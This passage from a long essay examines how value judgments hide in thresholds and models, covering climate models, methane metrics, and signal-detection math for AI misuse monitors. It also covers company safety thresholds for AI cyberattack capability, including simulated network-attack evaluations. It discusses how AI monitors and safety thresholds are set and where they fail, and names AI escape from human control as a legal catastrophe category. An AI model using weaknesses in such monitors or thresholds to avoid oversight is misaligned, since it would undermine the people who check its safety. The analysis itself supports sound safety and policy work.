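Jeffrey's argument partly applies to a monitor that only publishes probabilities. If the office sent each hospital the probability that a report described a real attack, a large hospital with technicians on duty all night might investigate at 1%, while a clinic with one part-time technician might wait for 20%. Each could set its own threshold, as the doctor and the veterinarian could. Google DeepMind's conversation scanner works this way until it has given each exchange a probability of harm, and different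 teams could in principle apply different thresholds to that probability.

But the office would still have chosen which attacks to estimate and how to count the unexplained failures in its records. Its probabilities would also have to be reliable. Hospitals can check forecasts of common attacks against what happens, but nobody can yet check a forecast of an AI catastrophe that way. This is a serious form of the difficulty Jeffrey admitted. Each hospital would also need someone to read the numbers and choose a threshold. If the office's software came with a suggested cut-off of 10% and busy hospitals kept it, the office would in practice have set the threshold for them.

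Jeffrey's solution also assumes that people can decide separately. The doctor can refuse the vaccine for the child while the veterinarian gives it to the monkey. But a government can't stop the release of an AI model that might help someone make a pathogen for cautious citizens and allow it for the rest. Publishing the probability would let everyone see what the government knew, but the government would still have to apply one threshold to everyone.

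## How values become hidden in climate models and metrics

Climate science is a hard case for the proposal that an office publish only probabilities and let the people who receive them set their own thresholds. Climate probabilities come largely from computer models, and those models still reflect what earlier scientists and their funders thought was worth predicting well.

### How old priorities enter a climate model

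A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Individual clouds are smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas and adjust the numbers in those formulas until the results resemble past observations. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 and 2012 that social values enter through such choices. Parker reconstructs his argument in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*.

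Values first enter climate models through choices that the evidence leaves open. Suppose one cloud formula gives more accurate rainfall and another gives more accurate temperatures. The modeller has to decide which matters more, and that often depends on what people care about. Scientists put more effort into predicting droughts than into predicting air pressure high above the ground, because droughts ruin harvests. The resulting model will tend to be better at predicting the quantities its builders favoured.

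Later modellers rarely start from scratch. One American climate model had more than a million lines of code, written by over 100 people. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, explain why old choices survive even when priorities change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early cloud formula makes a model 0.5°C too warm, and that later modellers choose a sea-ice formula that makes it 0.5°C too cold. The errors cancel, so replacing the cloud formula with a perfect one would leave the whole model 0.5°C too cold, and modellers have good reason to keep the old one. Philosophers call such a choice entrenched.

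Scientists then estimate probabilities, for example by running many models, or one model with many different settings, and looking at how the results are spread. If 18 of 20 models show more than 2°C of warming, a simple method gives a probability of 90%. If earlier modellers had cared more about other quantities, the models would be somewhat different, and perhaps only 16 of the 20 would show that much warming. The published probability would be 80%, even though scientists would know just as much about the climate.

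Winsberg thinks the reasons for particular choices are mostly lost, and he does not claim to know them. He thinks the values lie in the "nooks and crannies" of the code, where nobody can list them.

### Why reporting a probability does not remove the influence

A follower of Jeffrey can answer many such cases. Suppose a laboratory would rather overstate a chemical's danger than miss it, so it chooses a test that catches every sick rat but also flags 10% of the healthy ones. If the test flags 28 of 100 rats, the laboratory can correct for the false positives and estimate that about 20 are sick (20 plus 10% of the other 80 is 28). A laboratory with the opposite priorities could choose a different test, correct for that test's errors and also arrive at about 20, so the values affect the choice of test but not the final estimate.

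Parker and Winsberg argue that scientists often can't do this with a complex model. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If *H* is a hypothesis, *e* the new evidence and *B* everything the scientist already knows, then

*p*(*H* | *e* & *B*) = *p*(*H* | *B*) × *p*(*e* | *H* & *B*) ÷ *p*(*e* | *B*).

The bar means "given". Nothing in the formula refers to what anyone wants. But scientists can't calculate with everything they know about the atmosphere, so they replace *B* with *B*′, which leaves out some of that knowledge and uses a simplified model for the rest.

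Modelers' priorities can affect the probabilities their models produce, as an invented flood forecast shows. Floods occur in 10% of years, and this spring has been wet. In one model, wet springs come before 80% of flood years and 20% of other years, so the probability of a flood is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. A second model, whose builders cared more about summer heat, uses 60% instead of 80%, which lowers the probability to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. To correct either result for its model's simplifications, the forecasters would need to know what probability all their knowledge supports, but they built the models because they could not work that out.

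Asking experts for their own estimates may not help much, because their intuitions come partly from working with the same models. Agreement between models is reassuring only if the models do not share simplifications, and many of them share code. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* concludes that scientists can meet Jeffrey's ideal in some fields, where their choices of method add little uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, but not in climate science.

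This influence differs from wishful thinking, because a German weather agency that works hardest on rain in Germany does not make its Hamburg forecasts too wet or too dry. The harm is more likely to fall on people whose needs were a low priority. Parker and Winsberg imagine African countries that rely on global forecasts made by European and North American modellers who did not prioritize African rainfall. People in those countries would get poorer warnings of floods and droughts, and might not know that the forecasts were worse for them.

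### Convenience and wider ranges

Parker accepts that evidence leaves many modelling choices open, but she denies that social values must settle them. A team may add a process to its model because it already has the code, its members understand that process best, or a leading laboratory has added it. Clouds affect so many quantities that scientists with different priorities would all want to model them better. Majszak (2025) adds that climate scientists also settle uncertain choices by intuition and by skills they can't fully put into words.

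A model's poor rainfall forecasts for Africa therefore do not show that its builders cared less about Africans. The builders may have run out of computing time, although farmers who get a bad forecast are no better off for that reason. Parker's point undermines the idea that the probabilities carry a coherent set of moral or political views. It does not show that the probabilities depend only on evidence, because convenience is a practical consideration rather than evidence.

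Parker also objects that the probabilities in Winsberg's argument are too precise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, usually reports broad categories instead. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. In its fifth assessment, every model projection for two high-emission scenarios showed more than 2°C of warming by 2100, but the IPCC called that outcome only "likely". Parker and Winsberg think the IPCC would probably have used the same word if only 96% of the projections had shown that much warming.

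Wide ranges also limit how much modeling priorities affect planners' decisions. In 2007 the IPCC's likely range for warming ran from 40% below the average of the models to 60% above it, so an average of 3.0°C gives a range of about 1.8 to 4.8°C. If different priorities had moved the average to 3.1°C, the range would have been about 1.9 to 5.0°C, and few planners would have acted differently.

This reply is strong when the inherited influence is small compared with the range. It is weaker near the edge of a category, where a small change in the models can move a finding below "likely". Scientists also have to decide how wide to make the range, and someone who is especially worried about warming beyond its upper end has reason to want it wider. Their sense of what is plausible may also come from the models they know.

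Scientists are still tempted to publish precise figures, and Parker worries that they sometimes publish estimates they would not fully accept as their own. She describes a British project that published detailed probabilities for future climate in 2009 and advised users to rely on the distribution only between its 10% and 90% levels. The project acknowledged elsewhere in its report that it had left out some significant sources of uncertainty.

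### Estimates for a water manager

If scientists can't keep values out of climate estimates, they might at least use the values of the people the estimates are for. Parker and Lusk (2019), in *Incorporating user values into climate services*, propose that scientists who prepare climate information for a client ask which errors the client most wants to avoid and, where the science leaves the choice of method open, choose the method that makes those errors less likely.

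*Political Legitimacy in the Democratic View* (Lusk 2020) gives the example of a manager planning the water supply from Lake Mead, a reservoir on the Colorado River. Suppose three rainfall models look equally credible and predict two, four and seven years of drought in the next twenty. The average is a little over four, but overestimating the supply could be disastrous, so the scientists may give the manager the seven-year projection. They face the same choice when they estimate uncertainty, because they can extend the range further towards low water than high.

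A farmer deciding whether to sell her land might fear the opposite error, because she would lose her livelihood if she sold and the drought never came. The manager's figure would mislead her if she found it in a public report and took it as the best estimate. Parker and Lusk therefore want scientists to say openly how they used a client's values.

Lusk also considers whether a client's values are legitimate when the results affect public policy, since nobody elected the client. His answer depends on where the work falls in public decision-making. If a representative body has already decided that research on the river should focus on the worst case, scientists should follow that decision even if a particular client prefers otherwise. If the client will offer the results as one set of reasons in a later public debate, scientists may use the client's values.

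Winsberg (2024) argues in *Managing Values in Science* that this proposal and many like it ask for something impossible, because they assume that people can specify their values and give them to a scientist. Winsberg understands values as the weights a person gives to every possible outcome. These weights are too numerous to list and hard to separate from the person's beliefs about what will happen. The argument seems too pessimistic about Lake Mead, where "don't overestimate the water" is enough to choose among three projections. It is more convincing about the code used to produce each projection. The manager can't say which cloud formula she would have wanted thirty years ago, because nobody knows how that choice now affects the projections for the lake.

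### A tonne of methane and a tonne of carbon dioxide

A value can also be hidden in a single number. A government that wants to slow warming has to compare projects that cut different gases, and *Metrics for methane emissions*, a working paper from Germany's Öko-Institut, explains that it needs a metric to do so. The most common one is the global warming potential over 100 years, or GWP100. For a period of *H* years,

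GWP(*H*) = extra heat trapped by a tonne of the gas over *H* years ÷ extra heat trapped by a tonne of carbon dioxide over *H* years.

Methane lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere on average, so a tonne of it causes roughly four fifths of its warming in the first 20 years. Much of a tonne of carbon dioxide is still there after a century. Methane's warming effect relative to carbon dioxide therefore shrinks as the two gases are compared over a longer period.

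According to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use*, the IPCC's latest full assessment of the physical science, from 2021, gives methane from livestock and other biological sources a factor of 27.0 over 100 years. Over 20 years the factor is about 80. Methane that leaks from gas wells and coal mines has slightly higher factors, 29.8 over 100 years and about 82 over 20 years, because it eventually turns into carbon dioxide and so adds carbon that had been underground.

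Suppose a country's livestock emit one million tonnes of methane a year and its power stations emit 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The country can afford to tackle only one source at first, so its officials rank the two by carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Period | Livestock (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Power stations (million tonnes of CO₂) | Larger source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 27 | 50 | Power stations |
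| 20 years | 80 | 50 | Livestock |

Measuring the two gases cannot show which period is right. People who want to protect others from the heat of the next two decades have reason to choose 20 years, while those more worried about the climate their grandchildren will live in have reason to choose 100. A government with a precise goal, such as the lowest possible peak temperature, could use physics to find a suitable metric, but it would have to choose the goal first.

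When the IPCC published global warming potentials for 20, 100 and 500 years in 1990, it called the three periods "candidates for discussion". Governments adopted 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and kept it for reporting under the Paris Agreement. New York State's 2019 climate law chose 20 years instead. The choice is easy to overlook because the usual unit, "tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent", omits the period. An official could read that the country emits 77 million tonnes without learning that the figure would be 130 million if calculated with the 20-year values.

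### The dispute over GWP*

Neither period shows well how a steady source of methane affects temperature. If a herd of cattle stays the same size for decades, its new methane mostly replaces older methane that is breaking down, so the herd keeps the planet warmer than it would otherwise be but adds little further warming. A power station that burns the same amount of coal every year, however, keeps raising the temperature.

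Researchers proposed a metric called GWP* (pronounced "GWP star") to capture this difference. It depends mainly on how much a source has changed over the past 20 years. If *E* is this year's methane and *E*₂₀ is the methane from 20 years ago, the version in a set of workshop slides from the IPCC comes to

27 × (4*E* − 3.75*E*₂₀).

A new source of one tonne a year therefore counts as 108 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for its first 20 years and 6.75 tonnes a year after that. Over a century this adds up to 2,700 tonnes, the same total as under GWP100, but 80% of it falls in the first 20 years.

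The physical case for GWP* is good. The slides compare a country that permanently cuts its methane by 50 million tonnes a year with one that permanently cuts carbon dioxide by the GWP100 equivalent, 1,350 million tonnes a year. The effects are similar after 100 years, but the carbon dioxide cut does less to limit peak warming.

Under GWP*, the invented country's livestock count as only 6.75 million tonnes if their emissions have not changed for 20 years. If they emitted 1.1 million tonnes of methane 20 years ago, they now count as minus 3.4 million tonnes, as though they were removing carbon dioxide from the air.

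Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner objected in 2019 that this can be unfair between countries. Suppose a poor country with no cattle builds up a herd that emits 100,000 tonnes of methane a year. For 20 years the new herd counts as 10.8 million tonnes, more than the rich country's steady herd, which emits ten times as much methane. This accounting treats the rich country's past emissions as a kind of entitlement and penalizes the poor country for trying to catch up.

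Defenders of GWP* reply that the metric describes added warming correctly, and that who should pay for warming is a separate question. Governments could also apply it to the whole history of each herd, which would make the rich country responsible for far more than the poor one. If the rich country's herd is 100 years old, it has built up 2,700 million tonnes, against 216 million for the poor country's herd after its first 20 years.

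The reply is right about the formula, but governments choose the starting date, and they can choose one that suits them. In 2025 New Zealand, a large exporter of dairy products and meat, lowered its 2050 target for cutting biological methane from 24–47% to 14–24%. It based the new target on causing no further warming beyond the 2017 level. That goal is coherent, and scientists can calculate the cuts it requires, but its baseline includes the warming that New Zealand's herds were already causing in 2017. A country with few cattle might reasonably dispute that baseline.

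### When the world passes 1.5°C

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to try to limit warming to 1.5°C above "pre-industrial levels". The agreement does not define which years were pre-industrial or specify how long the temperature must stay above 1.5°C for the limit to count as exceeded.

Scientists usually measure warming from the average temperature for 1850–1900, largely because few places kept reliable records before then. Industry had already been burning coal for about a century. The IPCC's best estimate is that the world warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and that period, though the true figure could be zero. At a rate of 0.25°C a decade, warming by a tenth of a degree takes about four years. The baseline illustrates Parker's point because scientists chose it for convenience, yet it still affects when a warning is triggered.

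The length of the averaging period matters more. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, put 2024 at 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average, and in January 2026 it put 2025 at 1.44°C. Measured by single years, the world passed 1.5°C in 2024 and fell back below it in 2025. The WMO's figures for 2023 to 2025 average 1.48°C, but those from Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, average just above 1.5°C. When the WMO announced the 2024 figure, it said that one year above 1.5°C did not mean the world had missed the Paris goal, which refers to warming over decades. In March 2025 it reported that long-term warming was between 1.34 and 1.41°C.

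A single year is an unreliable guide to whether warming has passed 1.5°C, because natural swings such as El Niño can raise the temperature for a few months and then fade. The IPCC dates the crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average is above 1.5°C. This rule gives few false alarms, but scientists can't confirm the crossing until ten years after it happens. At 0.25°C a decade, underlying warming would by then be about 1.75°C. A negotiator who needs a figure that nobody can dispute may accept the delay, but the government of a low-lying island has more reason to accept an occasional false alarm in return for an earlier warning.

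As a compromise, Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office and colleagues suggested in 2023 averaging the past ten years of measurements with a forecast for the next ten. This would remove most of the delay, but it would also make the warning depend on climate models, and therefore on whatever priorities shaped their development.

### Inherited judgments in AI monitors

Designers of AI monitors also build on older work. Suppose Rivera and Holt's office saves time by buying a classifier that a bank trained on its own incident reports. The bank's staff had labelled an incident "serious" if it cost a lot of money. The office rates attacks by hours of lost care, but the classifier will still tend to miss attacks on poor rural clinics, and changing its threshold will not fix that.

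A judgment is likely to stay hidden in this way if designers reuse an old component, adjust newer parts to work with it, and have no record of the reasons for its design. This is more likely when the component is hard to replace. If a company has tested its AI models on the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for years, switching to a better one would make new scores hard to compare with old ones, and the company would have to reset its alert thresholds. It may therefore keep the old benchmark, just as climate modellers keep an old cloud formula because it is hard to replace.

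In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that abuse-detection classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Labellers were less likely to call such tweets offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective, a popular tool for scoring the toxicity of text, gave high scores to harmless phrases in the dialect. In 2021, Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind used Perspective's scores to make language models less toxic, and the models became worse at handling texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. Labellers' judgments about short pieces of text, often made without knowing who wrote them, had affected what a different kind of AI system could do.

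Retraining a classifier on new labels is much easier than rebuilding a climate model. But engineers have to know which labels to doubt, and Sap and colleagues found the problem only because they thought to compare dialects.

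## Calculating the values a threshold implies

Sap and colleagues found a value judgment in a set of labels because they guessed where to look, but a judgment in a threshold is often easier to find. Anyone who knows how many cases a monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises can calculate how bad a miss would have to be, compared with a false alarm, for the threshold to make sense.

In Rivera and Holt's trial year, a threshold of 40 would have caught three more attacks than a threshold of 70 and raised 180 more false alarms, or 60 for each extra attack caught. Choosing 40 over 70 therefore makes sense only if a missed attack is at least 60 times worse than a false alarm. Holt puts the ratio at 30, so his preference for 70 is consistent. If the office had adopted 40 without explanation, a hospital manager could have done this division and asked whether the office thinks a miss is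 that bad.

### Costs, base rates and the best threshold

Signal detection theory is a general method for calculating the values a threshold implies. Since the Second World War, researchers have used it to set thresholds for medical tests, weather warnings and fraud detectors. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) applied it to the argument from inductive risk in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*. Defenders of that argument had said that values should affect thresholds but had not said by how much.

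A case is either dangerous or harmless, and a monitor either flags it or doesn't. That gives four outcomes: a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a harmless case correctly left alone. The designer assigns a value to each. The harm of a miss is how much worse it is to miss a dangerous case than to catch it. If a disease has no treatment, for example, failing to diagnose it does little harm, however terrible the disease is. Similarly, the harm of a false alarm is how much worse it is to flag a harmless case than to leave it alone.

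The designer also needs to know how well the score separates dangerous cases from harmless ones. For each possible threshold, she works out the share of dangerous cases it would flag (the hit rate) and the share of harmless cases it would flag (the false-alarm rate), then plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. A very strict threshold puts both rates near zero, and a very lax one puts both near 100%. Between these ends, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens if the score is good, but is a straight diagonal if the score is useless.

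Moving up the curve brings more hits and more false alarms. The designer should keep going until the extra hits are no longer worth the extra false alarms, which happens where

slope of the curve = (harmless cases ÷ dangerous cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The slope is how much the hit rate rises for each small rise in the false-alarm rate. The base rate matters because, when danger is rare, a one-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds far more cases than the same rise in the hit rate. In a simpler form of the rule, if a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the designer should flag any case with more than a 1-in-101 chance of being dangerous.

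The costs assigned to errors depend on a judgment about which harms to count. In one of Kaivanto and Steel's examples, medical researchers priced the four outcomes of a test for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $1,798 more than a detected one, mostly because of lasting damage to what the patient could earn and do. A false alarm cost $105 more than a correct all-clear, so a miss was about 17 times as costly. The $105 covered only medical bills, not the fear of a patient wrongly told that she has been poisoned. A doctor who thought that fear mattered would want a stricter threshold for a positive result.

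### Tuberculosis in three countries

Kaivanto and Steel's main example starts from a 1971 tuberculosis study by Lusted, who asked about the value of right and wrong diagnoses. The answers covered the benefit to the patient and to society, as well as the physician's self-esteem and reputation. Lusted concluded that a miss was 400 times worse than a false alarm.

Kaivanto and Steel kept that ratio, imagined a rather weak test and changed only the base rate.

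| Population | People with tuberculosis per 100,000 | Best false-alarm rate | Share of sick people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 1.6% | 13.6% |
| Romania | 118 | 10.3% | 40.1% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 870 | 78% | 96.4% |

In the American population, about 2,000 people are healthy for each one who is sick. Even a doctor who considers a missed case 400 times as bad as a false alarm should flag only the highest scores there, and the test will miss most of the sick. With the same values, a doctor in Lusaka should flag nearly everyone. Three doctors with identical values should therefore use very different thresholds, and a critic can't conclude from a strict threshold that a doctor cares little about missed cases.

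Some philosophers make roughly that mistake when they argue that the 5% significance level is too strict wherever missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel show that whether it is too strict also depends on how many of the hypotheses in a field are true. For a fairly powerful experiment, the 5% level is the best choice when the two ratios in the formula multiply to 3.63. If a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, the 5% level is still right when there are about 36 false hypotheses for each true one, and it is too lax when there are more.

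A single threshold for everyone can also imply unequal values. Tuberculosis is up to 17 times more common in American prisons than among Americans generally. If prison doctors use the general threshold, and the test works equally well on prisoners, their practice is consistent with treating a missed illness in a prisoner as only about 23 times worse than a false alarm, instead of 400 times. Kaivanto and Steel say one can interpret this as placing a lower value on prisoners' lives.

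No prison doctor needs to hold that view. Kaivanto and Steel use "implicit" to describe values that would justify a threshold if someone accepted them, whatever the real motive was. The doctors may simply have copied a number from a manual, like the people in Magnus's examples who use thresholds that nobody weighed. The calculation is still useful because it lets prisoners ask a precise question. The doctors can defend the ratio or dispute the base rate, and if they can do neither, they have a reason to change the threshold.

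### A million conversations

An invented example shows how the method works for a monitor of AI. A company scans 1,000,000 conversations with its model, 100 of them dangerous. The classifier's scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for harmless conversations and 2 for dangerous ones. There are 9,999 harmless conversations for each dangerous one, so if a miss is *R* times worse than a false alarm, the best threshold is

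1 + ½ × ln(9,999 ÷ *R*).

| Cost ratio (*R*) | Best threshold | Dangerous conversations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.30 | about 10 | about 480 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | about 44 | about 15,700 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | about 84 | about 159,000 |

Every row uses the same classifier and the same conversations. At a ratio of 100, which many people might consider cautious, the company should let 90 of the 100 dangerous conversations pass. The right ratio depends partly on what happens after a flag. If a reviewer glances at the text for half a minute, a ratio of 10,000 is not absurd. If the company reports the user to the police, a false alarm is much worse, so the ratio should be lower.

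An outsider can work backwards from the company's threshold to the ratio it implies. If the threshold is 2.5 and 100 conversations are dangerous, the formula gives a ratio of about 500. If 1,000 are dangerous, the same threshold implies a ratio of only about 50. The company may not know which number is right, since many of the dangerous conversations it misses are never discovered. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the base rate is a guess, so the implied ratio can only be a range, perhaps a very wide one.

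Someone might object that no number of false alarms could outweigh one terrorist attack. The ratio would then be infinite, and the company would have to flag all million conversations. A company that flags fewer might answer that it has reviewers for only 500. Its budget then sets the threshold, and the implied ratio reflects how much protection that budget buys, but the company could still choose to hire more reviewers.

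A better classifier would make the dispute smaller. If dangerous conversations averaged 4 instead of 2, the thresholds for the three ratios would catch about 80, 92 and 98 of them, with about 800, 5,000 and 23,000 false alarms. People with very different values would then disagree over 18 dangerous conversations instead of 74. Kaivanto and Steel similarly find that, in general, a given change in values has less effect on the balance between a test's two kinds of error as the test improves.

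The method itself makes the moral assumption that losses to different people can be added together, so that enough wasted half-minutes outweigh a death. As Orwat and colleagues pointed out, many people reject this kind of addition when rights are at stake. Kaivanto and Steel do not try to say which losses should count or how to value them.

### A stated preference in financial warnings

Economists who build early-warning models for financial crises often state the preference explicitly in the model. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, tested 89 indicators on data from 18 rich countries. Banking crises were too rare for their purpose, so they tried to predict booms in share and property prices that ended in a serious slowdown. An indicator gives a warning in any quarter when it rises above a set point in its own past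 range. The warning is correct if one of these booms starts within the next six quarters.

Alessi and Detken use the Greek letter θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, for how much a central banker minds missing a crisis compared with hearing a false alarm. Her loss is

*L* = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of calm periods with a false alarm).

A banker who ignores the indicator misses every crisis and has a loss of θ. One who always assumes that a crisis is coming has a loss of 1 − θ. The indicator helps her only if its loss, *L*, is lower than both, so its usefulness is the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, minus *L*.

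Suppose an indicator misses 30% of crises and gives false alarms in 20% of calm periods. For a banker with θ = 0.5, the loss is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 and the usefulness is 0.25. For a banker with θ = 0.2, the loss is 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.22. Ignoring the indicator would give her a loss of 0.20, so its usefulness to her is −0.02. Earlier researchers had usually asked only whether the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate was below 1. Here that ratio is 0.29, so the indicator would have passed easily, and neither banker would have learned that its usefulness depended on her preferences.

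Even a stated preference can mislead, though. A committee might settle on θ = 0.5 as a compromise without realizing that it treats a missed quarter as much worse than a false alarm. This setting gives equal weight to the share of dangerous quarters missed and the share of calm quarters that trigger false alarms, and there are many more calm quarters than dangerous ones. If one quarter in ten comes before a crisis, a banker with θ = 0.5 is treating each missed quarter as nine times worse than each false alarm. With θ = 0.2, she still treats it as 2.25 times worse.

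In a footnote, Alessi and Detken guess that central bankers' θ is usually below 0.5, although the financial crisis may have raised it. They reason that a central bank can soften a crash afterwards with low interest rates and emergency lending, but the public will be angry if it "spoiled the party" because of a false alarm. Even after a correct warning, critics may call the bank too strict, since nobody can see the crisis it prevented. The first reason concerns the whole economy, but the others mainly concern the banker's reputation, and a builder who expects to lose his job in the next crash has no reason to share them.

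Their main finding also depends on θ. The two best indicators were the "global private credit gap", which measures how far lending across countries has risen above its trend relative to GDP, and the "global M1 gap", which does the same for cash and money in current accounts. Alessi and Detken claim only that such indicators would help policymakers who are about equally averse to the two errors.

### Three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks

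AI developers rarely publish anything like θ, and their thresholds are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) looks for minimum thresholds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could share, starting with the companies' mid-2026 wording on cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the expected harm a model adds, which must be "at severe scale". OpenAI defines its two levels by what a model can do. A model is "high" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets". It is "critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic had no threshold. In an earlier version of its policy, it said that such abilities might pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear, and it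 dropped the category in the February 2026 version.

These differences had consequences in April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as "high" and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy did not require a response to the stronger result, although a developer can take precautions beyond those its policy requires.

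To put such thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm. For each of ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of a national power grid, they calculate

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The calculation adds up the harm that AI contributes across the ten kinds, then adjusts the total for who can use the model. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1, public download as 2, and access for vetted customers as a small fraction of 1.

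Public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause an estimated $67.9 billion of extra damage a year. The benchmark used for acceptable harm is $1 billion, a figure from California's law on advanced AI. To meet it, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

### The choice of a damage baseline

That 1.5% depends on how much damage cybercrime does without AI, because every dollar figure in the model scales with this baseline. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion a year, from a study that put the figure between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to it in 2024. With the FBI's figure as the baseline, public access would add about $2.3 billion of damage, and the developer could meet the benchmark by cutting effective access to 44%. Public release fails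 the test with either baseline, but the lower one would require much weaker safeguards.

This choice is mostly factual. Many victims never report a crime, and the FBI gets no reports from most of the world, so Anterola and colleagues are right to treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound. But the $500 billion estimate also includes what people spend to defend themselves, and it leaves out stolen designs and damaged reputations. Better surveys would not settle whether buying security software counts as harm. The estimate is what Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, because its definition of "damage" contains a value judgment.

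The estimate also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from the most common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Kaivanto and Steel argue that a calculation like this one should include benefits as well as harms. Anterola and colleagues agree that it needs to model defense, and point out that public access would remain far above the benchmark even if defenders entirely cancelled out the most common attacks.

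It is harder to say whether $1 billion is the right benchmark. California's law applies that figure to a single incident, but about 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from huge numbers of small frauds and infections. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the benchmark only as a rough guide. Someone who thinks a law on catastrophes should prevent sudden disasters could accept their estimate and still object that it mostly counts the wrong kind of harm.

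They openly admit that their other inputs are weak. They chose the ten kinds of attack and their sizes so that the damage would add up to $500 billion, and they have no source for the numbers that adjust for access.

### One success in how many trials

Anterola and colleagues suggest, without relying on these dollar figures, that a developer should add safeguards once its model completes the simulated network attack even once. No model released before 2026 had done so, and they regard the first completion as a real change in what AI can do. They also think that a threshold of any success at all is "harder to dispute" than a success rate of, say, 5%, because nobody has to justify choosing 5%.

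A statistical condition is meant to prevent one lucky run from being enough to cross the threshold. Evaluators calculate a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result, and count the threshold as crossed only if the bottom of the range is above zero. But a single success shows that the true rate is not zero. With one success in ten trials, the bottom of the usual 95% range is about 0.25%, and with one in fifty it is about 0.05%. The condition therefore adds nothing, and one lucky run is still enough to cross the threshold.

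The number of trials therefore determines the success rate a model needs to cross the threshold, as the 5% would have done. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten trials (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 92% chance in fifty. A model has an even chance of crossing the threshold in ten trials if its true rate is 6.7%, and in fifty trials if its true rate is 1.4%. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the number of trials in advance, but they do not propose one. Whoever picks it will be deciding how capable a model must be before it needs safeguards, though they may think they are only settling a routine detail of test design.

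Computing power poses a similar problem. Models succeed more often when they can use more of it for the attack, so the proposal fixes the amount. A designer could deal with the trials openly by requiring the bottom of the range to be above 5%, which would take three successes in ten trials. Mythos Preview would then have crossed the threshold in April, and GPT-5.5 would not have. The designer would have to explain why 5% was the right number.

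A threshold at the first success may also discourage developers from testing thoroughly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises against setting the limit for intolerable risk at "anything detectable by any means available". Raman and colleagues worry that developers would have less reason to measure carefully if any small effect counted against them. Under Anterola and colleagues' rule, a developer that wanted to avoid safeguards would prefer ten trials to fifty. The two proposals don't entirely conflict, because crossing Anterola and colleagues' lowest threshold leads to extra safeguards rather than a ban, and Raman and colleagues also want small effects to prompt closer investigation.

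Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, such as a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert for models that anyone will be able to download. They also mention that when a result is uncertain, a developer can compare the limit with either its best estimate of the added danger or the top of the plausible range. Suppose the limit is a 15% increase and the best estimate is 10%, with a range of 2% to 18%. The model passes on the first comparison and fails on the second. The second makes sense for someone who thinks missing a danger is much worse than delaying a safe model.

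For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that the companies had in effect already accepted. Anthropic's policy referred to twice the normal rate of progress, meaning two years' progress in one. OpenAI's referred to five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If "several" means three, both thresholds represent an extra year's worth of progress. Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold rate because it is the least demanding for the companies. By their measure, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was 2.66 times the earlier trend, so the model did not cross this threshold, but it would have crossed one set at twice the trend over the same period. A minimum that every company can accept is easier to adopt, but the companies' agreement does not show that it is safe.

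They propose no working threshold for biological attacks. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that no one can check estimates of their frequency, chance of success or death toll against experience.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Legislators have been more willing than most developers to define catastrophe in numbers. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits the definition to three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control.

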